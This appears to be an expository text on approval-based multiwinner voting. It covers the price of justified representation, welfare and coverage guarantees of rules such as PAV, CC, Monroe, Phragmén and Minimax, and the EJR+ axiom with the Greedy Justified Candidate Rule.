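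In *The Price of Justified Representation*, Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021) study how much welfare and coverage a committee must give up to satisfy justified representation (JR), regardless of the voting rule. For each profile, they divide the highest welfare of any committee by the highest welfare of a committee that satisfies JR. The welfare price of JR is the supremum of this ratio over all profiles with k seats. The coverage price is defined the same way, with coverage in place of welfare.

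A utilitarian guarantee uses the worst committee that a rule may return, but the price uses the best committee that the axiom allows. Using the worst one would be uninformative, because the ratio would be zero for every committee size. This is because JR sometimes rules out no committee. Suppose 100 voters fill ten seats and each approves a different candidate. No ten voters agree on anyone, so no group is entitled to a seat. If ten more candidates are standing whom nobody approves, a committee of those ten satisfies JR with no approvals.

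If the price of JR is P, no rule satisfying JR can have a utilitarian guarantee above 1/P. The rule that always picks the JR committee with the most approvals has a guarantee of exactly 1/P.

The profile with a bloc of √k voters shows that the welfare price is at least k/(2√k − 1) when k is a perfect square. This is slightly more than √k/2, and for 100 seats it is 5.26. For an upper bound, Elkind and colleagues use a two-stage procedure called GreedyCC:

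1. Run sequential CC for as long as its next choice covers at least n/k uncovered voters.
2. Fill any remaining seats with the most approved candidates not yet elected.

The first stage fills at most k seats, because each choice covers at least n/k new voters. When it stops, every candidate has fewer than n/k uncovered supporters, as JR requires. The second stage can't undo this, so it can choose candidates to increase welfare.

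Let r be the number of seats left for the second stage. The final committee contains the r most popular candidates, because any of them not chosen in the first stage are chosen in the second. Their approvals total at least r/k of AV's welfare, so if r is at least 2√k, the utilitarian ratio is at least 2/√k.

If r is smaller, the first stage must have filled most of the seats, which limits how many approvals any candidate can have. The first choice is a candidate with the most approvals. The next k − r − 1 choices each cover at least n/k voters who don't approve her, so neither she nor any other candidate has more than (r + 1)n/k approvals.

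Let a be the average number of approvals among the r most popular candidates. AV's welfare is at most ka. GreedyCC's committee has ra approvals from these r candidates. At least k − 2r of its other members come from the first stage, and each of them has at least n/k approvals. The ratio is therefore at least

r/k + (k − 2r)n/(k²a).

The second term is smallest when a is as large as possible. Putting in (r + 1)n/k gives

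r/k + (k − 2r)/(k(r + 1)).

For large k, this is close to r/k + 1/r, the same trade-off as in the bad profile, and is again smallest near r = √k. With 100 seats, it is at least 0.172 for every r, so the price is at most 5.82.

Elkind and colleagues state that for every β below 2, the price is at most (1 + √k)/β once the committee size k is large enough, so it grows like √k/2. PAV's original guarantee had given an earlier upper bound of 2 + √k, about twice as high. Brill and Peters later closed the remaining gap with a different rule, so the price is exactly k/(2√k − 1) when k is a perfect square.

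The loss stays this low only because all candidates count equally, which means a seat for a group of quota size always adds at least n/k approvals. *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* measures welfare by weighting each approval by the candidate's quality score, and under this measure the loss can be much larger. Suppose 100 voters fill 100 seats. Ninety-nine of them each approve one candidate of their own with quality 0.01, and the last voter approves 100 candidates with quality 1. JR requires electing all 99 weak candidates, which leaves one seat for a strong one. Welfare is then 1.99 out of a possible 100. As the quality of the weak candidates approaches zero, the loss approaches a factor of k.

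### Why JR costs no coverage

The coverage price of JR is 1, because CC's committee always satisfies the axiom. If it didn't, at least n/k voters who share an approved candidate c would have no approved member, so at most n − n/k voters would be covered. A covered voter depends on a member if she is the only member that voter approves. Each voter depends on at most one member, so some member has at most (n − n/k)/k voters who depend on her, which is fewer than n/k. Replacing her with c would therefore raise coverage, which contradicts the fact that CC's committee maximizes it.

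JR never conflicts with coverage because it requires only a first representative for a group. Lower quota and EJR also entitle large groups to second and third representatives, and filling those extra seats can reduce coverage. Elkind and colleagues show that the coverage price of EJR is 4/3, so EJR never forces coverage below the limit of about 3/4 of the maximum.

### Finding the best JR committee

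The price is based on the JR committee with the most approvals, which is NP-hard to find. GreedyCC quickly finds a committee that satisfies JR, and counting approvals is enough to maximise welfare if JR is not required. But Elkind and colleagues prove that, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/2, it is NP-hard even to find a JR committee whose welfare is within a factor of k^(1/2−ε) of the best JR committee's.

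Their proof starts from the problem of choosing as few lines as possible in a network of points joined by lines, so that every line is either chosen or shares an endpoint with a chosen one. To turn a network into an election, they make each point a voter and each line a candidate whom its two endpoints approve. They add y more voters, who all approve the same list of popular candidates. The number of seats is half the number of voters, so the quota is two. Any two voters joined by a line are then entitled to representation, and JR holds only if the elected lines solve the network problem.

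Each line elected adds two approvals to welfare and each popular candidate adds y, so the JR committee with the highest welfare elects as few lines as JR allows. For example, a network of 100 points with y = 10 gives 110 voters and 55 seats. If ten lines are enough, 45 seats remain for popular candidates, and welfare is 20 + 450 = 470. If the network needs 50 lines, only five seats remain, and welfare is 100 + 50 = 150. For large networks, it is NP-hard to distinguish those that leave many seats for popular candidates from those that leave few. When y is close to the square root of the number of points, welfare in the two cases differs by more than a factor of k^(1/2−ε).

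GreedyCC runs in polynomial time, and its welfare is within a factor of about √k/2 of AV's, and therefore of the best JR committee's. By this hardness result, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve much on that factor in the worst case unless P = NP.

However, GreedyCC can lose a lot of welfare in elections where JR itself costs nothing. Elkind and colleagues give a family of examples, one of which has 400 voters and 200 seats:

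- The voters form two halves, L and R, of 200 each.
- Every two voters in L have a candidate whom only they approve.
- Each voter in L also has a partner in R, and again there is a candidate whom only the two of them approve.
- A further 100 candidates all have the same 20 supporters in R.

AV's welfare is 100 × 20 + 100 × 2 = 2,200. A JR committee can match it by electing the 100 popular candidates and 100 others who together cover all of L. GreedyCC first elects one popular candidate. If ties are broken unfavorably, it then elects 180 candidates who each cover a voter in R and her partner in L, followed by ten more for the 20 voters left in L. Only nine seats remain for popular candidates, so welfare is 20 + 360 + 20 + 180 = 580, about 26% of the maximum.

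A less ambitious aim is a JR committee that is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other committee gives some voter more approved members without giving another voter fewer. The JR committee with the highest welfare is always Pareto optimal. Any committee that improved on it in this way would have more approvals and still represent everyone already represented, so it would be a JR committee with higher welfare. But Dong (2026), in *Jointly Satisfying Pareto Optimality and Justified Representation is NP-Hard*, shows that finding any committee with both properties is NP-hard. ChatGPT Astra found the initial proof, which Dong verified and rewrote.

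The problem becomes tractable if preferences have a simple structure. Suppose each voter and each candidate occupies an interval on a line, and a voter approves the candidates whose intervals overlap hers. In this case, Elkind and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best JR committee exactly.

### Is proportionality a compromise?

Proportional committees often fall between those of AV and CC, and Lackner and Skowron at first conjectured that proportionality could be defined as a compromise between the two. They rejected the idea after constructing a non-proportional rule with better guarantees for both welfare and coverage.

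The rule is called α-CC-AV, where α is a number between 0 and 1. It first chooses ⌈αk⌉ candidates (αk rounded up) to cover as many voters as possible. It then fills the remaining seats with the most approved of the other candidates.

The representation guarantee of α-CC-AV is at least α. If we list CC's full committee in any order and credit each voter to the first member she approves, the ⌈αk⌉ members with the most credit cover at least a fraction α of the voters whom CC covers. The first step of α-CC-AV does at least as well. The rule's utilitarian guarantee is at least 1 − α − 1/k, because the second step fills at least (1 − α)k − 1 seats and the final committee contains at least that many of the most popular candidates.

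Lackner and Skowron set α = 0.76 and compare the rule with the limits for proportional rules. With 81 seats, the figures are:

| | α-CC-AV, at least | Proportional rules, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian guarantee | 0.24 − 1/81 ≈ 0.228 | 2/9 − 1/81 ≈ 0.210 |
| Representation guarantee | 0.76 | 3/4 + 3/644 ≈ 0.755 |

The welfare comparison determines the threshold. Both figures contain −1/k, so the comparison favours α-CC-AV when 0.24 exceeds 2/⌊√k⌋. This requires ⌊√k⌋ to be at least 9, which means at least 81 seats. The threshold is this high partly because the limit rounds √k down. With the exact ratio s/k + 1/s − 1/k, the comparison favours α-CC-AV from 70 seats. The coverage figure exceeds the limit from 39 seats, but that limit applies only to rules with lower quota or EJR, for the reason given above. A merely weakly proportional rule can have full coverage, in which case α-CC-AV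 beats it only on welfare.

The gap in welfare widens as committees grow. With 10,000 seats, a proportional rule can guarantee at most 2% of AV's welfare, while α-CC-AV still guarantees almost 24%. Lackner and Skowron conclude that proportionality is a third aim, separate from welfare and representation, and not the best way to balance them.

A rule with better guarantees on both objectives may not give better results on both in every election. The next table shows the results of α-CC-AV with α = 0.76 on the two bad profiles for 100 seats, where CC fills 76 seats and AV fills 24. In the second election, the proportional committee gives the bloc 50 seats and the other voters 50.

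| Election | Committee | Utilitarian ratio | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc of 10, 90 other voters | Proportional | 0.19 | 1 |
| | α-CC-AV | 0.325 | 0.85 |
| Bloc of 100, 100 other voters | Proportional | 0.505 | 0.754 |
| | α-CC-AV | 0.258 | 0.879 |

In each election, α-CC-AV does better than the proportional committee on one objective and worse on the other. The comparison of guarantees combines the proportional committee's lowest welfare ratio, which occurs in the first election, with its lowest coverage ratio, which occurs in the second. In the first election, α-CC-AV also leaves 15 voters without an approved member, although JR entitles each of them to one.

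The result doesn't carry over to small committees either. With nine seats, the limits for proportional rules are 5/9 for welfare and 7/9 for coverage. To guarantee more than 7/9 of the best coverage, α-CC-AV would have to fill eight seats by CC, leaving only one for AV. If a large group approves the same nine candidates and nine other voters each approve one candidate nobody else approves, the rule elects two of the popular candidates. Its welfare guarantee is therefore at most 2/9, less than half the limit for proportional rules.

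## How do the established rules compare as the committee grows?

With 100 seats, PAV's welfare guarantee is close to the 19% limit for proportional rules, while Monroe's rule, which is also proportional on party-list profiles, guarantees only 1%. Lackner and Skowron proved bounds that allow these comparisons for many existing rules.

### How the rules work

Sequential PAV uses PAV's score but fills the seats one at a time. In each round, it elects the candidate who raises the score most, where each supporter who approves x of the members already elected adds 1/(x + 1) to the score. Unlike PAV, it runs in polynomial time.

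Sainte-Laguë Approval Voting (SLAV), which Lackner and Skowron introduced, changes PAV's weights so that a voter's approved committee members add 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on to the score, instead of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. On party-list profiles, SLAV reproduces the Sainte-Laguë method, just as PAV reproduces D'Hondt. The p-Geometric rules use the weights 1, 1/p, 1/p² and so on, where p is a fixed number.

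Monroe's rule, from 1995, assigns each voter to one committee member so that all members represent the same number of voters, up to rounding. A committee's score is the number of voters assigned to a member they approve, under the best possible assignment. If parties with 60, 20 and 20 voters compete for ten seats, each member represents ten voters, so only a 6–2–2 split gives everyone an approved representative. With n voters and k seats, Greedy Monroe elects one candidate per round, choosing the one approved by the most remaining voters, counting at most n/k of them. It then removes n/k voters, including as many of those who approve the candidate as possible.

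Lars Edvard Phragmén treated each seat as one unit of load, which the member's supporters can split in any proportions. In each round, his sequential rule elects the candidate who keeps the heaviest total load on any voter as low as possible. The leximin version chooses all the members and loads together, minimising the heaviest load, then the second heaviest, and so on. Finding its winning committee is NP-hard, while the sequential rule is fast to compute.

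Minimax Approval Voting measures a voter's disagreement with a committee by counting the candidates she approves who are not on it and the members she doesn't approve. It elects the committee whose largest disagreement with any voter is smallest.

These rules often agree on simple profiles. In the 30/20/5 election from the first section, SLAV, sequential PAV, both Monroe rules and both Phragmén rules elect PAV's committee. Minimax elects one candidate from each triple, as CC does.

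### The bounds

The first table combines Lackner and Skowron's bounds with the tighter PAV bounds derived earlier. The logarithm is natural, and z, which is explained below, depends on k and p.

| Rule | Utilitarian guarantee, at least | At most | Representation guarantee, at least | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 1 | 1 | 1/k | 1/k |
| PAV | 2/√k − 2/k | 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k | k/(2k − 1) | k/(2k − 1) |
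| Sequential PAV | 1/(2√k) | 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k | 1/(log k + 2) | k/(2k − 1) |
| SLAV | 1/(2 + √(2k)) | 3/(2⌊√k⌋) | 3/5 | 2/3 + 1/(9k − 6) |
| Sequential Phragmén | 1/(5√k + 1) | 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k | 1/2 | k/(2k − 1) |
| p-Geometric | 1/(1 + z) | 2/z + 1/k | 1 − 1/p | p/(p + k/(k + 2)) |
| CC | 1/k | 1/k | 1 | 1 |
| Sequential CC | 1/k | 1/k | 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k | 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k |
| Monroe, Greedy Monroe | 1/k | 1/k | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/(k − 1) |
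| Leximin Phragmén | 1/k | 1/k | 1/2 | k/(2k − 1) |
| Minimax | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next table groups the rules by how fast their utilitarian guarantee falls and evaluates the formulas for 25 and 100 seats.

| Growth of utilitarian guarantee | Rule | Welfare, 25 seats | Welfare, 100 seats | Coverage, 100 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | AV | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1/√k | PAV | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.18 to 0.19 | 0.503 |
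| | Sequential PAV | 0.10 to 0.36 | 0.05 to 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.503 |
| | SLAV | 0.11 to 0.30 | 0.062 to 0.15 | 0.60 to 0.67 |
| | Sequential Phragmén | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 0.50 to 0.503 |
| (log k)/k | 2-Geometric | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.043 to 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| 1/k | CC | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 |
| | Sequential CC | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| | Monroe, Greedy Monroe | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| | Leximin Phragmén | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.50 to 0.503 |
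| Zero | Minimax | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For sequential Phragmén with 25 seats, the formula gives 0.038, but the table shows 0.04 because the rule always elects a most approved candidate first, which guarantees 1/k.

Increasing the committee from 25 to 100 seats roughly halves PAV's guarantee and quarters CC's, while the bounds for 2-Geometric fall by a factor of between 2.5 and 3. With 10,000 seats, PAV guarantees almost 2% of AV's welfare, 2-Geometric between 0.1% and 0.2%, and CC 0.01%.

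### PAV, SLAV and sequential PAV

SLAV gives less weight than PAV to a bloc's later seats, which lowers welfare when the bloc's candidates are popular. Suppose there are 100 seats, 14 voters approve the same 100 candidates, and 100 other voters each approve one candidate whom nobody else approves. Under SLAV, the bloc's seventh seat adds 14/13 points and its eighth 14/15, while any other voter's candidate adds one point. SLAV therefore elects seven of the bloc's candidates and 93 others, for 98 + 93 = 191 approvals. AV's committee receives 1,400, so SLAV's ratio is 0.136, slightly below the published upper bound of 0.15. PAV gives the bloc 13 or 14 seats, and its ratio is at least 0.19.

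In 2020, the welfare guarantee with 100 seats was known to lie between 0.083 and 0.19 for PAV and between 0.062 and 0.15 for SLAV. Because these ranges overlapped, Lackner and Skowron could rank the two rules on welfare only by experiment. Baychkov later proved a lower bound of 0.18 for PAV, which is above SLAV's upper bound of 0.15, so PAV has the better guarantee.

SLAV guarantees more coverage than PAV whenever there are at least four seats, because its coverage guarantee is at least 3/5. This bound comes from the swap argument for PAV's coverage, with SLAV's weights in place of PAV's. In the bad profile for PAV, one bloc wins all k seats and leaves none for small groups that are each 1/k of its size. For the bloc to win every seat under SLAV, each group can be at most 1/(2k − 1) of its size, so together the groups are only about half as large as the bloc, and the committee covers about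 two thirds of the electorate.

For sequential PAV, the swap argument isn't available, because a committee built in rounds may allow a swap that raises its score. Lackner and Skowron instead add up the points gained in each round. The following version of their argument is for 100 seats. Let U be AV's welfare, and suppose sequential PAV collected less than 0.086U. Then in every round, the unelected members of AV's committee would have more than 0.914U approvals between them, so at least one would have p ≥ 0.00914U. By the inequality between harmonic and arithmetic means, electing her would add at least

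p²/(0.086U + p) ≥ 0.00087U

to the PAV score. The rule's own choice adds at least as much, so after 100 rounds the score is at least 0.087U. Welfare can't be lower than the PAV score, which contradicts the assumption. The guarantee with 100 seats is therefore at least 0.086. The published formula gives 0.05 because its constant also has to work for very small committees.

### From AV to CC by changing p

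At p = 1, every approved member counts fully, so the p-Geometric rule is AV. As p grows, a voter's second and later approved members count for less relative to the first. Once p exceeds n + 1, all voters' extra members together are worth less than covering one more voter, so the rule always maximises coverage.

In the 30/20/5 election, the largest group's first three seats add 30, 30/p and 30/p² points, and the middle group's first seat adds 20. If p is below about 1.22, then 30/p² is above 20 and the largest group takes all three seats, as under AV. For p between 1.22 and 6, the rule elects PAV's committee. Above 6, the largest group's second seat adds less than 5 points, so the smallest group gets a seat and the committee is CC's.

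The bounds follow the same pattern. With 100 seats, they are:

| p | Utilitarian guarantee | Representation guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.15 to 0.37 | 0.09 to 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 0.063 to 0.14 | 0.33 to 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.043 to 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.023 to 0.057 | 0.80 to 0.84 |

The lower bound on coverage holds because each voter adds less than 1 + 1/p + 1/p² + … = p/(p − 1) points, however many members she approves. If the elected committee covers v voters, it therefore scores at most v · p/(p − 1). It also scores at least as much as CC's committee, which scores at least one point for each voter it covers. So v is at least (p − 1)/p of CC's coverage.

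The welfare bounds use the Lambert W function. W(x) is the number w that solves w · e^w = x, so W(e) = 1, for example. It grows slightly more slowly than the logarithm. It enters through the swap argument. Let c be the most approved member of AV's committee whom the rule left out, and let r be k times her approvals, divided by the rule's welfare. AV's welfare is then at most 1 + r times the rule's. Since no swap can raise the p-Geometric score, r ≤ p^(k/r). The largest possible r turns this into an equation, and taking logarithms gives

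r · log r = k · log p.

With w = log r, this becomes w · e^w = k log p, so w = W(k log p). The solution is the z in the first table:

z = k log p / W(k log p).

For p = 2 and 100 seats, k log p is 69.3, W is 3.11 and z is 22.3. The guarantee is therefore at least 1/23.3, or about 0.043.

The logarithm arises because a bloc gains seats slowly as it grows under these rules. With p = 2, a bloc has to double in size to take one more seat from voters who each support a different candidate. Suppose 63 voters approve the same 100 candidates and each of 100 others approves one candidate of her own. The bloc's sixth seat adds 63/32 points and its seventh would add 63/64, while each of the other candidates adds 1, so 2-Geometric gives the bloc six of the 100 seats. The committee receives 378 + 94 = 472 approvals, which is 0.075 times the 6,300 that AV's committee receives. PAV would give the bloc at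 least 62 seats.

This profile gives a worse ratio than the one used for the published upper bound of 0.10. For p close to 1, the published upper bound on coverage is looser still. Suppose each of ten groups of 236 voters approves its own ten candidates, and each of 90 groups of 100 voters approves its own single candidate. With p = 1.1, the large groups' candidates fill all 100 seats, and the committee covers 2,360 of the 11,360 voters whom CC can cover. The ratio is 0.21, compared with an upper bound of 0.53 in the table.

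Lackner and Skowron conclude that adjusting p can achieve any desired compromise. This is roughly right for a given committee size, but a value of p that suits one size may not suit another. For every fixed p above 1, the utilitarian guarantee falls like (log k)/k, so maintaining it in larger committees requires moving p towards 1. With p = 1.1 and 10,000 seats, the guarantee is at most 0.011, compared with at least 0.0198 for PAV. Lackner and Skowron's discussion of the experiments lists 5-Geometric among the rules of order 1/k, but by their theorem its guarantee is of order (log k)/k, like that of 2-Geometric.

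### Why Monroe and leximin Phragmén do no better than CC

A single election accounts for the low welfare of both rules. It has 100 seats and 1,000 voters, who form 100 groups of ten. Each group has its own candidate, whom all ten members approve. There are also 100 common candidates, whom nine of the ten voters in every group approve.

Each common candidate has 900 approvals, so AV's committee has 90,000. Monroe's rule assigns ten voters to each member. Every voter gets a representative she approves only if the group candidates fill all the seats, because the tenth voter in each group approves no one else. Monroe's rule therefore elects the 100 group candidates, who have 1,000 approvals in total, or 1.1% of AV's welfare. With larger groups that still contain only one such voter, the ratio approaches 1/k. Greedy Monroe can elect the same committee if ties are broken against the common candidates.

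CC also elects the group candidates, because both it and Monroe count at most one member per voter. The hundred common candidates whom most voters approve therefore count no more for each of those voters than one would. Monroe assigns each member an equal share of the voters, which prevents a large party from getting too few members on party-list profiles, but a voter's second approved member still adds nothing to the score.

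Proportionality doesn't require this loss. The committee of 100 common candidates satisfies EJR, because the only voters who approve none of its members are the tenth voters of the groups, and no two of them approve the same candidate. PAV elects this committee because the last common candidate adds 900/100 = 9 points to the PAV score, while a group candidate in her place would add about 1.1. The committee leaves 100 voters uncovered but receives 90 times as many approvals as Monroe's committee.

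Leximin Phragmén also elects the group candidates. Their total load is 100 units, which the 1,000 voters can share equally at 0.1 each. Any other committee leaves at least one voter with no load, so another voter must carry more than 0.1.

The sequential rule first elects a common candidate, which puts a load of 1/900 on each of her 900 supporters. Each further common candidate adds another 1/900, so the heaviest load after 100 of them is only 0.111. Electing a group candidate, even in the first round, would put a load of 0.1 on each of her supporters. The sequential rule therefore fills every seat with a common candidate and matches AV's welfare. The leximin rule gives up 98.9% of the approvals to reduce the heaviest load from 0.111 to 0.1.

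The extra computation thus makes leximin Phragmén worse on welfare, because it optimises the loads more strictly and the loads have little to do with the number of approvals. It doesn't improve the guaranteed coverage either. Both Phragmén rules cover at least half as many voters as CC, by the same argument. Suppose CC covers M voters and the rule covers v. If v is less than M, some unelected candidate has at least (M − v)/k supporters whom the committee doesn't cover. They carry no load, so electing her would put at most k/(M − v) on each of them. The heaviest load can't exceed this, or the rule would have elected her instead of a member whose supporters carry it. But the v covered voters share k units of load, so at least one of them carries k/v or more. Therefore M − v ≤ v, which means v is at least M/2.

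Monroe's coverage guarantee is also close to 1/2, because a popular member gets credit for only a few of her supporters. Suppose 2,000 voters, in 200 groups of ten, elect a committee of 100. Each group supports its own candidate, and the first 100 groups also support one shared candidate. She covers 1,000 voters, but Monroe's rule counts her as representing only 20. The committee therefore gets the same score whether most of the other seats go to candidates from groups she already covers or from the other 100 groups. One of Monroe's winning committees covers 1,010 voters, while CC covers 1,990.

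Lackner and Skowron regard these losses as an argument against Monroe's rule and leximin Phragmén if welfare and coverage both matter. The welfare result supports this argument more strongly than the coverage result, because PAV guarantees hardly more coverage than either rule.

### Why Minimax guarantees nothing

Under Minimax, a single voter can decide the whole election. Suppose there are 100 seats, one voter approves 300 candidates, and the other 999 voters all approve the same 100 candidates, none of whom are on the first voter's list. If every member comes from the first voter's list, she disagrees with the committee on the 200 candidates she approved who weren't elected. Each of the others also disagrees on 200, her own 100 candidates and the 100 members. Giving the majority a seat would raise the first voter's disagreement by two, so the majority gets none.

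The Minimax committee has 100 approvals, compared with 99,900 for AV, and covers one voter out of 1,000. Both ratios approach zero as the majority grows, because Minimax depends only on the size of the largest disagreement, regardless of how many voters share it. The same construction works for every committee size, so both guarantees are always zero.

### Where the bounds are loose

Sequential Phragmén has the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds on welfare. With 100 seats, the upper bound is almost ten times the lower bound. Both bounds are of order 1/√k, so the guarantee declines at that rate as the committee size k grows.

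The gap between the bounds on sequential PAV's coverage is more serious because even the rate at which the guarantee changes with k is unknown. The lower bound again comes from adding up points. If the rule covers v voters and CC covers M, then in every round some member of CC's committee would add at least (M − v)/k points. Sequential PAV elects the candidate who adds the most, so its final score is at least M − v. Each covered voter contributes at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k ≤ log k + 1 points, so M ≤ v(log k + 2).

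No election can reach this bound with a committee of two or more. The voters contribute that much only if every voter the committee covers approves all its members. In that case the last round adds just v/k points, so M is at most 2v and the ratio is at least 1/2. Lackner and Skowron's later book lists a representation guarantee of about 1/2 for PAV, sequential PAV and sequential Phragmén, but their earlier paper, which the book cites, proves this only for PAV and sequential Phragmén.

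Lackner and Skowron's paper includes reverse sequential PAV in its experiments but proves no lower bounds for it. The rule starts with all candidates elected and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the PAV score least, until k remain. It is weakly proportional, so the limit of about 2/√k on welfare applies. *Reverse Sequential Proportional Approval Voting Rule* (Papasotiropoulos, 2026) studies how far the rule satisfies EJR and how closely it approximates the best PAV score. A high PAV score alone doesn't determine how many approvals or covered voters the rule guarantees. More is known about the Method of Equal Shares, a newer rule that gives voters budgets. *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* (Baychkov, Brill and Peters, 2025) proves a utilitarian guarantee of order 1/√k for it.

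## Which proportional rules reach the limit, and does a stronger axiom help?

When the number of seats k is a perfect square, no proportional rule can guarantee more than 2/√k − 1/k of AV's welfare. With 100 seats, this limit is 0.19, and PAV guarantees at least 0.18. Brill and Peters proved that another rule reaches the limit exactly. That rule also satisfies an axiom stronger than EJR. It is one of several newer rules that work as if voters paid for committee members from equal budgets.

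### From EJR to EJR+

Under EJR, a group's claim depends on how many candidates its members all approve. A group large enough for three seats that agrees on only one candidate has a claim to only one seat. EJR+ requires agreement on just one unelected candidate, whatever the group's size. For every whole number ℓ from 1 to k, if at least ℓn/k voters all approve some candidate who was not elected, then at least one of those voters must approve ℓ or more committee members.

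EJR+ implies EJR. Suppose ℓn/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates. If all ℓ candidates have seats, every voter in the group approves at least ℓ committee members. If one of the candidates has no seat, the whole group approves her, so EJR+ guarantees that at least one voter in the group approves at least ℓ committee members.

Brill and Peters introduced EJR+ in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (2023). They noticed that existing proofs of EJR, including the one for PAV, do not rely on the assumption that the group agrees on ℓ candidates, so those proofs already establish a stronger property. EJR+ is also easy to check. For each unelected candidate and each ℓ, one counts the candidate's supporters who approve fewer than ℓ committee members. The committee violates EJR+ if any count reaches ℓn/k.

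### Three rules and an election

The Method of Equal Shares, which Dominik Peters and Skowron proposed in 2020, gives every voter a budget of k/n and charges 1 for each seat. A candidate's supporters split this cost equally, except that a voter who can't afford an equal share pays whatever she has left. In each round, the rule elects the candidate for whom the largest individual payment is lowest. It stops when no remaining candidate has supporters who can pay 1 in total.

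The Greedy Justified Candidate Rule starts with an empty committee. It repeatedly finds the EJR+ violation that involves the most voters and elects the candidate who causes it, until no violations remain.

GreedyEJR finds the largest ℓ for which some group of at least ℓn/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates. It elects those candidates, removes the group and repeats this with the remaining voters. Finding such groups can take exponential time, whereas the other two rules are fast.

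Brill and Peters compare the rules on an election with 24 voters and 12 seats, so the quota is two voters.

| Candidates | Supporters |
|---|---|
| c1, c2, c3, c4 | One each: voters 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| c5, c6 | Voters 6–12 |
| c7, c8 | Voters 9–15 |
| c9 | Voters 5–10 |
| c10 | Voters 11–16 |
| c11 to c22 | Voters 17–24 |

Under Equal Shares, each voter starts with 1/2. Voters 17–24 spend all of it on c11, c12, c13 and c14, paying 1/8 each per candidate. The rule then elects c5, c6 and c7, whose supporters pay 1/7 each per candidate. Voters 9–12 pay for all three and have only 1/14 left each. The supporters of c8 could still raise its price of 1, but voters 13–15 would have to pay 0.24 each. The rule elects c9 and c10 first because nobody has to pay more than 0.21 for either. The supporters of c8 then have only 3/7 between them, and the rule stops with nine members.

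The Greedy Justified Candidate Rule can elect the same candidates except c9. Leaving c9 out does not violate EJR+. Her six supporters could claim three seats, but two of them, voters 9 and 10, already approve three members. GreedyEJR can elect c11 to c14, c5, c6 and c10. That committee violates EJR+ because none of c9's six supporters approves more than two members. It satisfies EJR because c9 is the only candidate all six approve.

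### Affordable committees and empty seats

A committee is affordable if voters with k/n each to spend can pay exactly 1 for every member, with each voter paying only for members she approves. Equal Shares produces such payments directly. Under GreedyEJR, a group of ℓn/k voters has at least ℓ to spend, which covers its ℓ candidates.

Suppose that, under the Greedy Justified Candidate Rule, the voters in each violation split the new member's price equally. The number of voters in a violation never increases from one round to the next, so a voter whose last payment is in a group of s voters has paid at most 1/s each time. After that payment she approves at most sk/n members, so she has spent at most k/n in total.

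Priceability requires affordability and also that the supporters of any unelected candidate have no more than 1 left in total. Equal Shares always meets this extra condition, but the Greedy Justified Candidate Rule may fail to. In the example, its payments leave c9's supporters with 9/7.

All three rules can leave seats empty, because the supporters of each unelected candidate may have too little money left to afford that candidate. In the example, Equal Shares leaves three seats empty and 3 units unspent. Voters 1–4 have two of these units between them, but each approves a different candidate who costs 1. Sometimes no affordable committee fills every seat. If two voters each approve a different candidate for a single seat, each voter has only 1/2, so neither candidate is affordable.

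The rule therefore needs a second step, called a completion, to fill the empty seats. AV completion adds the remaining candidates with the most approvals, while CC completion adds those who together cover the most new voters. In the example, AV alone would collect 96 approvals, and CC would cover all 24 voters.

| Rule | Members | Approvals | Voters covered | After AV completion | After CC completion |
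|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Shares | 9 | 65 | 20 | 89 approvals, 20 covered | 68 approvals, 23 covered |
| Greedy Justified Candidate | 8 | 59 | 19 | 91 approvals, 19 covered | 63 approvals, 23 covered |
| GreedyEJR | 7 | 52 | 19 | 92 approvals, 19 covered | 62 approvals, 24 covered |

Two entries differ from the published example. The example lists 86 approvals for Equal Shares with AV completion, but the three added candidates have eight approvals each, which raises the total from 65 to 89. The example also lists full coverage for the Greedy Justified Candidate Rule with CC completion. But that rule leaves five voters uncovered before completion, and each of the four added candidates can cover only one of them, so at least one stays uncovered.

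### A rule that reaches the limit

Brill and Peters prove that the Greedy Justified Candidate Rule with AV completion has a utilitarian guarantee of 2/√k − 1/k. They consider the most approved candidate d who has no seat after the completion. Let p be the number of approvals d receives, and let α = pk/n, which is p measured in quotas.

Every member the rule itself elects has at least n/k approvals, and every member the completion adds has at least p. If α is below 1, no member has fewer approvals than d, so the committee has as many approvals in total as AV's committee.

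**Comparing the totals.** Now suppose α is at least 1. Let t be the number of members with at least p approvals, and T their total approvals. The other k − t members have at least n/k each. AV's committee has at most T + (k − t)p approvals, because everyone more popular than d is already among the t members. The utilitarian ratio is therefore at least

[T + (k − t)n/k] ÷ [T + (k − t)p].

This is smallest when T is as small as possible, which is tp. Substituting that value gives

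ratio ≥ 1/α + (t/k)(1 − 1/α).

We still need to show that t ≥ α. When the rule has dealt with every violation that involves p or more voters, everyone elected so far has at least p approvals. The p supporters of d no longer form a violation, so one of them, voter j, approves at least ⌊α⌋ of these members. If α is a whole number, or if j approves more than ⌊α⌋ of them, then t ≥ α.

Otherwise, j has paid at most 1/p for each of ⌊α⌋ members, for a total of less than α/p = k/n. She won't pay again, because the later violations involve fewer than p voters and can't include anyone who already approves ⌊α⌋ members. Part of her budget therefore stays unspent, so the rule can't have filled all k seats. The completion adds at least one member, who has at least p approvals, and t is again at least α.

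Putting t ≥ α into the inequality gives

ratio ≥ 1/α + α/k − 1/k ≥ 2/√k − 1/k,

since 1/α + α/k is smallest at α = √k.

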